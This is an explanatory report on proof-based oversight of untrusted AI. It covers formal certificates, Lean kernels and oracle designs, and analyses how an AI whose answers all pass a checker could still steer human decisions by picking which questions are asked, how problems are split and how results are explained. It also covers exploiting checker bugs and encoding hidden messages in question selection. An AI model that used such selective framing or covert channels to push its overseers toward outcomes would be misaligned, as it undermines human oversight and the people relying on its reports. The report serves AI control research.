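# How an AI Can Steer Decisions When All Its Answers Are Checked: Choosing Questions, Dividing Problems and Explaining Results

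## What a checked answer guarantees

Proof-based oversight is a family of proposals for getting useful work from an AI system whose goals nobody can verify. People accept an answer only if it comes with evidence that a simple, trusted program can check. The idea grew out of computer security research in the 1990s and became much more practical in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems became able to write very long formal proofs.

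The trusted program checks only the answer. Somebody still has to decide which question to ask, how to split a large problem into questions small enough to answer, and what to tell the people who will act on the result. An AI that also does this work may be able to influence a decision without ever giving a false answer. People disagree about how much influence this gives the AI. Some researchers in formal proof think that checking leaves humans a small job that they can do well, while some writers on AI safety think that the remaining job determines the outcome.

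### Certificates

Someone who claims that 8,633 is not prime can prove it by giving two smaller numbers, 89 and 97, which anyone can multiply to get 8,633. The pair is a *certificate*, which is evidence that accompanies an answer and that a simple trusted program can check without relying on whoever produced it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define a certificate as a short, easily checked object that witnesses a claim.

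Finding the pair takes more work than checking it. A person who tries the primes in order reaches 89 on the twenty-fourth division, but can check the pair with one multiplication. For a 250-digit number, the search can take thousands of years of processor time, while the multiplication still takes only an instant.

Also, a certificate establishes only one exact claim, called its *statement*. The multiplication shows that 8,633 equals 89 times 97, but not that 89 and 97 are prime. Showing that they are prime takes a second, easy check that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides either of them. If no pair arrives, the person who asked has learned nothing, since the number may be prime or the other party may have withheld the factors.

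### Statement, proof and checker in Lean

Formal proof extends the same trick from multiplication to any claim that mathematics can express. The mathematician Thomas Hales spent years turning his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, into a formal one. A formal proof, explains Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking, with software called a proof assistant. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, together with Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. In Lean, the claim about 8,633 looks like this:

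```
import Mathlib

theorem composite : ∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8633 :=
  ⟨89, 97, by norm_num⟩
```

The text from `∃` to `8633` is the statement that there are whole numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. The proof comes after `:=`. It supplies 89 and 97 and calls a routine to do the arithmetic. Lean expands the proof into explicit steps, each applying one of a fixed set of logical rules. A comparatively small program called the kernel, which is the *checker*, accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules and the last step yields the statement. The check would fail if the proof supplied 98 instead of 97.

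The kernel's input is a statement and a list of steps. It doesn't include who wrote the steps, how or why, so a proof from a hostile AI gets the same verdict as the identical proof from a careful mathematician. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which sets out rules for using AI in safety-critical design, includes this principle in its definitions. As long as the verifier is sound, the guarantee does not depend on how reliable the generator is, and an unreliable generator only produces more rejections.

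The checker also doesn't need to be as intelligent as the prover. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time to check one can grow in proportion to its length. One independent checker took less than half an hour to check all 17 million lines of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

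These guarantees depend on the checker being correct, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's checker, called its kernel, was not entirely correct. AI agents had become good at finding flaws in software, including the kernel, and Lean's developers published two post-mortems in August. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since October. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Its designer, Breitner (2026), recalls in *Riemann con leche* a worry that AI agents might look for a bug to exploit instead of doing the proof they were asked for, but had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

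The Lean Language Reference chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for the strictest procedure. In that procedure, a trusted person writes a file that contains only the statements to be proved. The untrusted party submits proofs, and a tool builds them in a sandbox, confirms that the statements match exactly, and checks the proofs with several independent kernels. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the comparison tool and its sandbox, the person who wrote the statements, and that the kernels don't all share a bug.

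That human can make a mistake, because a formal statement may not match the sentence it was meant to express. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a neat-looking "Fermat's Last Theorem" that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. From here on, this report assumes that the formal statement is faithful, to isolate the influence an AI still has in that case.

### The proposal to demand proofs from untrusted AI

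People have few good ways to find out the aims of an AI more capable than they are. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence, because an AI with bad aims also has reason to behave well while it is watched. Checking an AI's proofs avoids this problem, because the result of the check does not depend on the AI's aims.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, built a general programme on this fact. They argue that a system cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes, and that people can check its proofs with little computation whether or not it is aligned. They borrow the mechanism from proof-carrying code, a technique George Necula developed in the 1990s, in which the untrusted supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program meets the user's safety policy. They would apply the same rule to physical equipment, so that a DNA synthesis machine, for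 example, would not run without a proof that the job complies with a formal safety specification.

They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may do all of these except writing the specification, which humans do, "assisted by AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that nothing desirable is left out. No AI may write the checker. Both restrictions are weaker than they look. Assisting with the specification gives an AI a way to influence it. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has also written a checker, con-leche, and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which reduces the concern, but this still departs from the 2023 rule against AI-written checkers.

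Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI, partly because an adversary can manipulate beliefs and fake evidence but cannot fake a theorem. This is true of any single theorem, but an adversary may still be able to choose which theorems people see. Requiring proof would also exclude some good answers, since *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verifier will fail to certify some safe cases. It proposes that each output carry its own proof, which helps only when someone can find one.

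Finding proofs has stopped being the main obstacle in mathematics and in parts of software. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour and was about 500,000 lines long. According to Hales, Anthropic's AI-written formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the arrangement behind *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which is close to the 2023 design, a human sets the intent and reviews the specifications, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and no human reads either. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) would let an agent work in any way, but would require its proposed actions to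 carry a certificate that they satisfy an agreed rule.

The idea of making every powerful AI pass through such a gate is still a proposal, though. The British research agency ARIA opened a programme in early 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through what its revised thesis calls verifiable "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since narrowed to tools that let fleets of AI agents produce verified artefacts, and to cybersecurity. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of formal verification for AI agents that act in the world and found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful in meaning and useful. It found production use only for runtime monitoring, which watches an agent as it acts and gives guarantees for the next step or so.

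### From the question to the decision

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives a hopeful account of what is left for people to do: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." People need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much shorter than a whole generated proof and record what they wanted. Miranda acknowledges that this takes real understanding, and that machines might one day learn to ask the questions as well. The human's job is therefore small, provided that humans remain the ones who check the question. Writers on AI safety have questioned that condition for years, in one case through an imagined dialogue about an AI that only proves theorems.

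*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* includes a study of a wing spar, the main beam that runs along an aircraft's wing. An AI writes a program that generates the spar's shape, an automatic test accepts the shape only if its geometry matches a formal description, and human engineers judge separately whether the spar is adequate. Now suppose the AI also does some of the surrounding work, and the certificate is a formal proof about a computer model of the spar.

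| Step | What happens | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The AI recommends that the team settle first whether the spar holds at its maximum rated load | Nothing |
| Splitting the decision | The AI breaks "is it fit for service?" into static strength, fatigue and corrosion, and offers a proof for static strength only | Nothing |
| Stating the claim | The engineers approve a formal statement: in the model, stress stays below the limit at maximum load | The statement, as the claim to be proved |
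| Proving it | The AI finds a proof | Every step |
| Reporting it | The AI writes to the manager that the spar's strength now has a mathematical proof | Nothing |
| Deciding | The manager approves the spar | Nothing |

*Posing* is choosing which questions are asked and answered, and in what order. Political scientists call it agenda-setting. It includes leaving a question out, as happens with the question of fatigue in this example.

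*Dividing* means breaking a decision or problem into sub-questions and choosing which of them get a certificate. A different split, such as by phase of flight, would have been just as correct but would have shown the manager different facts.

*Explaining* means telling people in ordinary words what a checked statement means and what follows for their decision. The formal claim concerns a model at one load. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof of this kind covers only the property that someone chose to prove, within a simplified model that rests on assumptions, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. The AI's message to the manager mentions none of these limits. People can draw too much from a true description even when no hostile AI is involved. Xena points out that of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers released with Lean code in October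 2026, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. A reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" may well assume that the code states the main theorem.

Whether any of this matters depends on what it does to the decision, and a little probability makes that measurable. Let the manager begin with a 60% probability that the spar is fit for service. That is the *prior*, the probability before seeing a piece of evidence; the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Say that every fit spar passes the static test and that 70% of unfit ones pass as well, because most unfit spars fail by fatigue. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives a posterior of

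0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.6 / 0.88 ≈ 0.68.

A manager who approves anything above 65% approves this spar.

The *baseline* for comparison is what would have been asked and decided without the AI's choices. Suppose the team usually asks about fatigue first, a fit spar never fails the fatigue test, and this spar does fail it. The posterior probability that the spar is fit drops to zero, and the manager rejects it. *Residual influence* is the effect that an AI's posing of questions, dividing of problems and explaining of results has on a decision when every answer has passed the checker. Here, it changes the decision from rejection to approval.

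The AI's influence depends on the baseline, which is what the team would have done without it. If the team would have tested static strength first, stopped there and described the result in the same words, the same proof would have led to the same approval, and the AI's choices changed nothing. The 68% figure is right for a manager who assumes the static question came up by routine, but one who suspected that the AI had picked it to keep the team from considering fatigue would give a lower figure. In practice, the baseline is hard to determine because a team that has taken up an AI's suggestion rarely writes down what it would have asked instead.

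## The argument that correct answers can still steer

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of safe AI, and Bob speaks as one of its researchers. Alice's design is usually called an oracle AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested, according to the reference page *Oracle AI*.

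Alice first seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but Bob points out that it can manipulate whoever is listening. She then limits its output to a few bits and proposes asking only which of two policies is better. Bob answers that if the AI has the wrong goals, even that choice could lead towards a hostile AI. Finally, she lets it output only proofs of theorems that people have picked in advance, written in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite.

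Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. He says such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them." Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too. Bob replies that this would give the AI a "rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people design later AIs.

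The verdict of "useless" now looks too strong. Software security has many theorems that people can write down beforehand, and Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries are useful to anyone who runs those libraries. Bob's other point has held up better, since many people who use AI for research or engineering also want its help in working out what to prove.

### Five premises and their objections

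Bob's worry applies to any AI that works under a checker, and it breaks down into five premises:

1. What people decide depends on which questions they ask, how they divide the problem and how someone explains the answers to them.
2. The checker examines none of these choices.
3. An AI makes these choices better than its users can, so its users will let it.
4. The AI can foresee how its choices will affect the decision.
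5. Users cannot tell steering from help.

If all five premises hold, an AI can push decisions in a direction it has chosen while every answer it gives is correct. Later sections examine whether questions, options, divisions and explanations do move decisions (premise 1), how much influence remains when answers are checked for truth (premises 4 and 5) and who chooses the questions in AI-assisted research (premise 3). Premise 2 describes how checkers work today, and some of the procedures near the end are meant to change that.

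One objection to premise 1 comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in. A manager who eventually sees both the static and the fatigue result rejects the wing spar, whichever came first. So the choice of questions matters only when time or money runs out before all of them are answered. But that is the usual situation, and somebody also has to decide which questions are relevant. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems often act at this earlier stage, helping to define what the decision is about by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score.

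Engineers could answer premise 2 by requiring a certificate for the division of the problem as well. If they define "fit for service" formally, they can require the AI to prove that static strength, fatigue life and corrosion resistance together imply it. But the guarantee then depends on the definition, and the checker would accept one that left out fatigue. This answer works best in fields that settled their definitions before they began using AI.

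The evidence against premise 3 is that AI systems are not yet very good at choosing questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, then compared them with the papers those fields published in 2026. The proposals resembled the papers about 26% as closely as the papers resembled one another in the literature they cited, and 18% as closely in their ideas. When experts rated proposals without knowing where they came from, the ones that no human paper resembled did worst, so these were mostly weak ideas and not overlooked opportunities. At least four of the six models were lightweight ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest models may do better. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a similar weakness in telling promising directions from ideas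 that are new but trivial, and treats it as something to fix by training.

People may hand over these choices anyway, because it saves effort or because they don't notice. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), participants used a tool that showed them where an AI had shaped the goals of their work with it. One was surprised at "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them." None of the participants had first judged that the AI would decide better. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form, that users let the AI make these choices regardless of whether it makes them well.

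Premise 4 has become easier to believe. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to forecast results that came out after their training data ended. Errors were measured in standard deviations, which scale an effect by how much the outcome varies between people. Over 862 forecasts from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict, so an AI could tell fairly well which of its forecasts to rely on. In earlier work on 70 survey experiments, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions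 had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, equalling or beating human forecasters.

The GPT-4 predictions came from simulated survey answers, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against trusting such simulations just because they look realistic. Vivalt's test avoids this problem by scoring forecasts against measured results. But both the predictions and the test concern averages over many people, and an AI can't tell from an average what one manager will do on a particular afternoon. The average may be enough for an AI that advises thousands of managers.

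*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) bears on premise 5. It reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among readers who used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the chatbot group reported noticing any bias. No checker reviewed the chatbot's answers, so these figures show that steering can go unnoticed, but not that correct answers alone would steer as well. In a different setting, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way.

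Some users do notice the influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognised without being told that an AI was fitting its arguments to their personal information. Their rankings moved anyway, and they did not rate the AI any lower for it. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers in advance and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. Premise 5 is therefore false for some users, but the argument requires only that noticing the influence often fails to stop it.

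### Steering without intent

The five premises suit an AI with a plan, but much of the influence they describe doesn't require one. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent broad freedom to choose research topics and revised its instructions over 13 development runs. In one run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. Nobody had set out to make the agent study caches, but these topics resembled the limits that the instructions had placed on the run, and Fujimura concluded that the agent seemed to take its topics from its own working conditions. Fujimura then stopped specifying computer science as the field, added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal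 problems, and the chosen study moved from workflow caches to pollution in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so these were not controlled experiments.

The format of advice can itself affect decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two kinds of decision aid with 290 participants, one that recommends an answer and one that helps people weigh hypotheses for themselves. Performance was identical, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts shifted as much as novices. In a hospital, a shift like this could mean more needless operations and fewer missed tumours, or the reverse, with no change in overall accuracy.

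An indifferent oracle can also do harm. In his earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle cares about the consequences of its answers as the person asking does, and would warn them if something they value were at stake. An oracle without that concern would prove that the spar is strong enough and never mention fatigue, even though it had nothing to gain from the manager's mistake.

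Intent does affect where the influence leads. Unplanned biases in many different advisers may partly cancel out, but a single widely used model will tend to push everyone the same way. Fujimura's five final runs had no access to one another, yet the agent listed the same satellite data product in all five and built four of the five studies on it.

### Miranda's case that the human's job is small

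Miranda argues that the checker should check the answer and the human should check the question. He starts from a complaint in his own laboratory that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. He replies that checking is hopeless only if it means reading everything, and that with a formal proof people can read just the short statement. After an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, he added that expert review will not keep up as AI arguments become superhuman, which makes it more urgent to reduce the human's part in checking.

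Miranda would apply the method widely. He suspects that most of what people care about, including love, has a structure that mathematics could express. If so, many problems of oversight reduce to asking the right question. He thinks people are equipped to do that because it depends on knowing what they want. If machines never take over the job, he suspects it will be because knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human.

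The argument that checking answers prevents steering is convincing when someone chose the question before using the AI. For example, a mathematician who has wanted a proof of one conjecture for twenty years only has to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture.

However, "checking the question" covers two jobs, and Miranda gives humans both. One is to confirm that the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means, which is a small job because, as Miranda argues, statements are short. The other is to decide whether this was the right question to ask, and his argument about length doesn't show that this job is small. The spar manager could understand every symbol of the theorem about static strength and still approve a spar that will fail from fatigue, because the theorem doesn't mention fatigue. To notice the gap, the manager has to compare the question being asked with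 questions that nobody has raised, and a short statement doesn't make that easier.

He reasonably replies that experienced people already know to ask the missing questions. Aircraft engineers know about fatigue and have checklists, and a reader with a good checklist can spot the omission in minutes. The size of the human's job therefore depends on how well a field knows beforehand what to ask. Engineers know this well for wing spars, but it is poorly understood for new kinds of AI system, where people would most like to rely on certificates.

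### Residual influence as a change in probability

Comparing such cases requires a numerical measure of residual influence. The political scientist Robert Dahl offers a model for one in *The Concept of Power*. In his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The amount of power is the probability that B does it if A acts minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays without a threat from his professor, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him for not reading it. The professor's power over whether he reads it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

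Residual influence has the same form:

R = P(decision, given the AI's choices) − P(decision, under the baseline),

where every answer has passed the checker. Take a spar that would pass the static test and fail the fatigue test, and a team that left to itself has an 80% chance of asking about fatigue first and a 20% chance of testing static strength and stopping there. Without the AI, the probability of approval is 0.2. With the AI's recommendation to settle static strength, and its proof, the probability is 1, so R = 0.8. If the decision has several possible outcomes, each has its own R, and together they add up to zero.

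Dahl points out that the measure does not depend on intent. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming, the father has a kind of negative power over him. This is useful here because an AI that steers by accident gets the same score as one that steers deliberately. Dahl also warns that no single scale combines the size of the change with the number of people affected and the kind of behaviour, so R for one decision can't simply be added to R for another.

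A good teacher has a large influence by this measure. Teaching consists largely of choosing questions, breaking problems into steps and explaining results, which are the same three kinds of influence. If a pupil's chance of giving up mathematics falls from 70% to 20% after a year with such a teacher, the teacher's influence on that decision is −0.5, and most people would welcome it. R measures only the size of an influence, so deciding whether it is good takes a separate judgement.

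An honest lobbyist can steer a decision by paying for a sound study of the jobs a pollution rule would eliminate, but for no study of the lives it would save. Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion, in which someone chooses the investigation and reports the result truthfully. If the rule's chance of passing falls from 60% to 45%, the lobbyist's influence on its passing is −0.15. If an equally good lobbyist on the other side then brings the chance back to 60%, their combined influence is zero, even though each has an influence when the other is already at work. An AI's influence will likewise depend on who else is advising.

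The measure does not distinguish the teacher from the lobbyist, but asking people afterwards whether they stand by their choice might. Salvi and colleagues let readers keep their book or take a dollar, then told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among readers whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. Most people who had kept a book stood by it, although some may only have been defending a choice they had already made.

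A search engine is harder to score because almost nobody searches the web without one. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, describes Foundem, a British price-comparison site that dropped from Google's top three results to the 70s when Google changed its algorithm in June 2006. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it at the top, so their rankings provide a baseline. A search engine can push a site down like this without showing a single false page. Rival AI models could also provide a baseline if they were independent of one another, but that is doubtful, since Zhong and colleagues cite several studies that found the ideas of different models highly similar.

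### No agenda is neutral

There may be no neutral list of questions to measure an AI against. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, imagine the head of food services for a city's schools, who finds that what children eat depends on the order of the dishes. A random order separates the burgers from the buns and, though it seems fair, leaves the children at some schools with worse diets than others. She could try to copy what the children would choose on their own, but it is unclear what that means when their choices depend on the order, and the dishes have to be in some order.

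Search engines raise the same difficulty. A search engine is usually considered neutral if it ranks pages by relevance alone. Phillips-Brown objects that relevance has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", one page may explain in detail how hurricanes form, while another has less detail but covers a much more famous storm. Relevance alone doesn't determine how to weigh detail against fame, so the ranking must depend on some other value. *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (Grimmelmann, 2011) examines eight possible meanings of a neutral search engine and concludes that none of them works. Listing research questions or tests for a spar also requires weighing several dimensions, such as cost, urgency and the severity of a failure.

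Residual influence can still be measured without a neutral baseline, as long as the baseline is stated. The e-book experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

| Baseline | Readers choosing a sponsored book | Influence of the persuading chatbot (61.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 20% | 41.2 points |
| Search engine that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 38.8 points |
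| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 34.4 points |

The three figures measure different things. The last compares two chatbots that both put the sponsored books first, so it isolates the effect of what the chatbot wrote. All three are large enough that the finding holds whichever baseline a reader prefers, whereas an effect of three or four points would have been open to dispute.

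A clear purpose also narrows the dispute. Phillips-Brown accepts that relevance depends on the searcher's purpose, and that some purposes may settle the weighting. If a spar must survive a set number of flights, a question about fatigue is needed on almost any weighting. An institute asking an AI what to study next has no comparable requirement, so two reasonable baselines can give very different values of R.

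### Counting bits

Bob's phrase "rich output channel" suggests a different measure, which needs no baseline. Information theory measures a channel's capacity in bits, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possible messages. Suppose people fix five theorems in advance and the AI submits proofs. The AI controls only whether each proof arrives, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible outputs, or 5 bits. There are fewer if some of the theorems are false, because no proof of those will pass.

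Now let the AI choose which five questions to answer from a list of 1,000. The number of possible selections is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion,

and log₂ of 8.25 trillion is about 43 bits. If the order of the five questions also conveys something, the total rises to about 50. An AI that writes its own questions, or explains the answers in its own words, has a far larger channel still.

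The number of bits an AI can send through a channel limits what it can bring about. If a team will act in one fixed way on each possible output, 5 bits can lead to at most 32 courses of action, and the team can check beforehand that all 32 are acceptable. This is the reasoning behind oracle designs that limit output. The 8.25 trillion possible selections of five questions are too many to check this way. The limit also applies to hidden messages, for example to another AI that reads the five questions as a code. One selection carries about as much information as five characters of text, but a new selection every week for a year adds up to about 2,200 bits, or 280 characters.

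The bit count does not measure harm. The AI that raised the question of static strength and left out fatigue was choosing one of three questions, which is less than 2 bits, and it got an unfit spar approved. An AI that picked its five questions at random would use all 43 bits without pushing decisions in any chosen direction. Alice's question about which of two policies is better has a one-bit answer, but Bob was still unwilling to let the AI give it.

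## Choosing which question gets answered

In the wing-spar example, the manager did not consider who had picked the question. Economists have shown that picking the question can still steer a listener who does consider this and reasons perfectly, within limits that simple arithmetic can establish.

### A prosecutor who must tell the truth

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, so he can't lie or hide results. But he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the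 expert witness. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get a conviction.

Without any investigation the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance of guilt is less than half. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants, but the prosecutor can get her to convict 60%.

Suppose his investigation reports either "guilty" or "innocent". He wants every guilty defendant to get the report "guilty", since a guilty person with the other report is a conviction lost. Let *x* be the share of innocent defendants who also get the report "guilty". By Bayes' rule, the judge who reads that report puts the probability of guilt at

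0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*x* ≤ 0.3, so *x* can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and therefore chooses *x* = 3/7. The report "guilty" then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

She could not do better with the reports she gets. Of every 100 defendants, the report "guilty" covers all 30 guilty ones and 30 innocent ones, so she would be wrong 30 times whether she convicted or acquitted them all. (The model assumes that she does what the prosecutor wants when the odds are even. If she didn't, he would choose an *x* slightly below 3/7.) When she acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent. Both results follow from the prosecutor's aim of winning as many convictions as possible. If she were more than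 barely convinced when she convicts, he could report a few more innocent defendants as guilty and still get convictions. If she ever acquitted a guilty defendant, he would have missed a conviction he could have won.

### Beliefs have to average out

The judge ends up at a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6, and at 0 with probability 0.4. Her average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. The average posterior equals the prior in any investigation, and Little (2023) explains why in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. Someone who expected a message to make her more convinced on average should raise her probability before hearing it. So nobody can systematically push up a rational person's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this requirement on the average is the only restriction, so for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation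 produces it.

A simple ceiling follows for decisions that are a plain yes or no. Suppose the listener starts at probability *p* and acts once she reaches a higher probability *t*. Each time she acts, her posterior is at least *t*, and all her posteriors must average to *p*. Therefore

P(she acts) ≤ *p* / *t*.

For the judge, this limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. The spar manager began 60% confident and approved above 65%, so no honest choice of question could get more than 0.6 / 0.65, or about 92%, of such spars approved. The static test gets 88% approved, so it is close to the best question for an AI that wants approval.

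### When choosing the question helps

Kamenica and Gentzkow call the person who chooses the investigation the sender and the person who decides the receiver. The sender is sure to gain if there is some information the sender would like the receiver to have, and if a small change in the receiver's belief would not change her decision. The first condition usually holds when the receiver is not already doing what the sender wants.

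The prosecutor example meets both conditions. The judge was going to acquit anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing by lowering her probability of guilt from 30% to zero in some cases, and doing so lets him raise it to 50% in others. If the receiver has a finite number of options, the second condition holds unless two of them happen to tie exactly as her best choice.

The size of the gain can be read from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. An investigation with two possible results corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and its value to the prosecutor is the height of the line at the prior. At the prior of 0.3, the line from belief 0 to belief 0.5 has a height of 0.6, and no other such line is higher.

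Without a jump in the manager's response, the AI may gain nothing by choosing the question. Suppose the manager allows the spar 10,000 flights multiplied by the probability that it is fit, instead of approving or rejecting it, and the AI wants as many flights as possible. With no test, the spar gets 6,000 flights. With the static test, it gets 6,818 flights 88% of the time and none 12% of the time, which also averages 6,000. Every other question gives the same average.

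Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist and a politician who sets a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist pays for either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how closely his wishes follow what is best for society. But industries do seem to pay for slanted studies, and one explanation Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest is that the intended audience isn't fully rational.

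An AI that can choose only the questions has the most room to steer all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release a product or approve a budget.

### One certified question

A single yes-or-no question with a checkable answer does nearly the same job as the prosecutor's investigation, without selecting 3/7 of the innocent at random. The following illustration is not from Kamenica and Gentzkow.

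Suppose there are 100 equally likely accounts of a burglary, and the defendant is guilty in 30 of them. Everybody agrees on this list, but nobody knows which account is true. The defendant was in the building that evening in all 30 guilty accounts and, perhaps because he works late, in 29 of the 70 innocent ones. An AI steering toward a conviction recommends settling one question, "Was the defendant in the building?" It returns the true answer with a certificate, here a digitally signed entry log that a simple program can verify.

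The answer is "yes" in 59 of the 100 accounts. After a "yes", the probability of guilt is 30/59, about 51%, so the judge convicts. After a "no", the probability is zero, so she acquits. (With 30 innocent accounts instead of 29, the odds after a "yes" would be exactly even.) The question is relevant, the answer is true and the certificate is sound. The AI's residual influence on conviction is 0.59 compared with asking nothing, and 0.59 − 0.30 = 0.29 compared with the court finding out directly whether the defendant did it.

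### What the judge gets out of it

The judge wants correct verdicts, so one can count them.

| What the judge learns | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's investigation | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Whether the defendant was in the building | 30 | 29 | 71 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A rational listener who understands how the investigation works does no worse on average with an honest answer than with no answer. She can always ignore the answer, so she changes her decision only when she expects the change to help. In the table, no choice of question can push her average below 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms real people, this suggests they are not fully rational.

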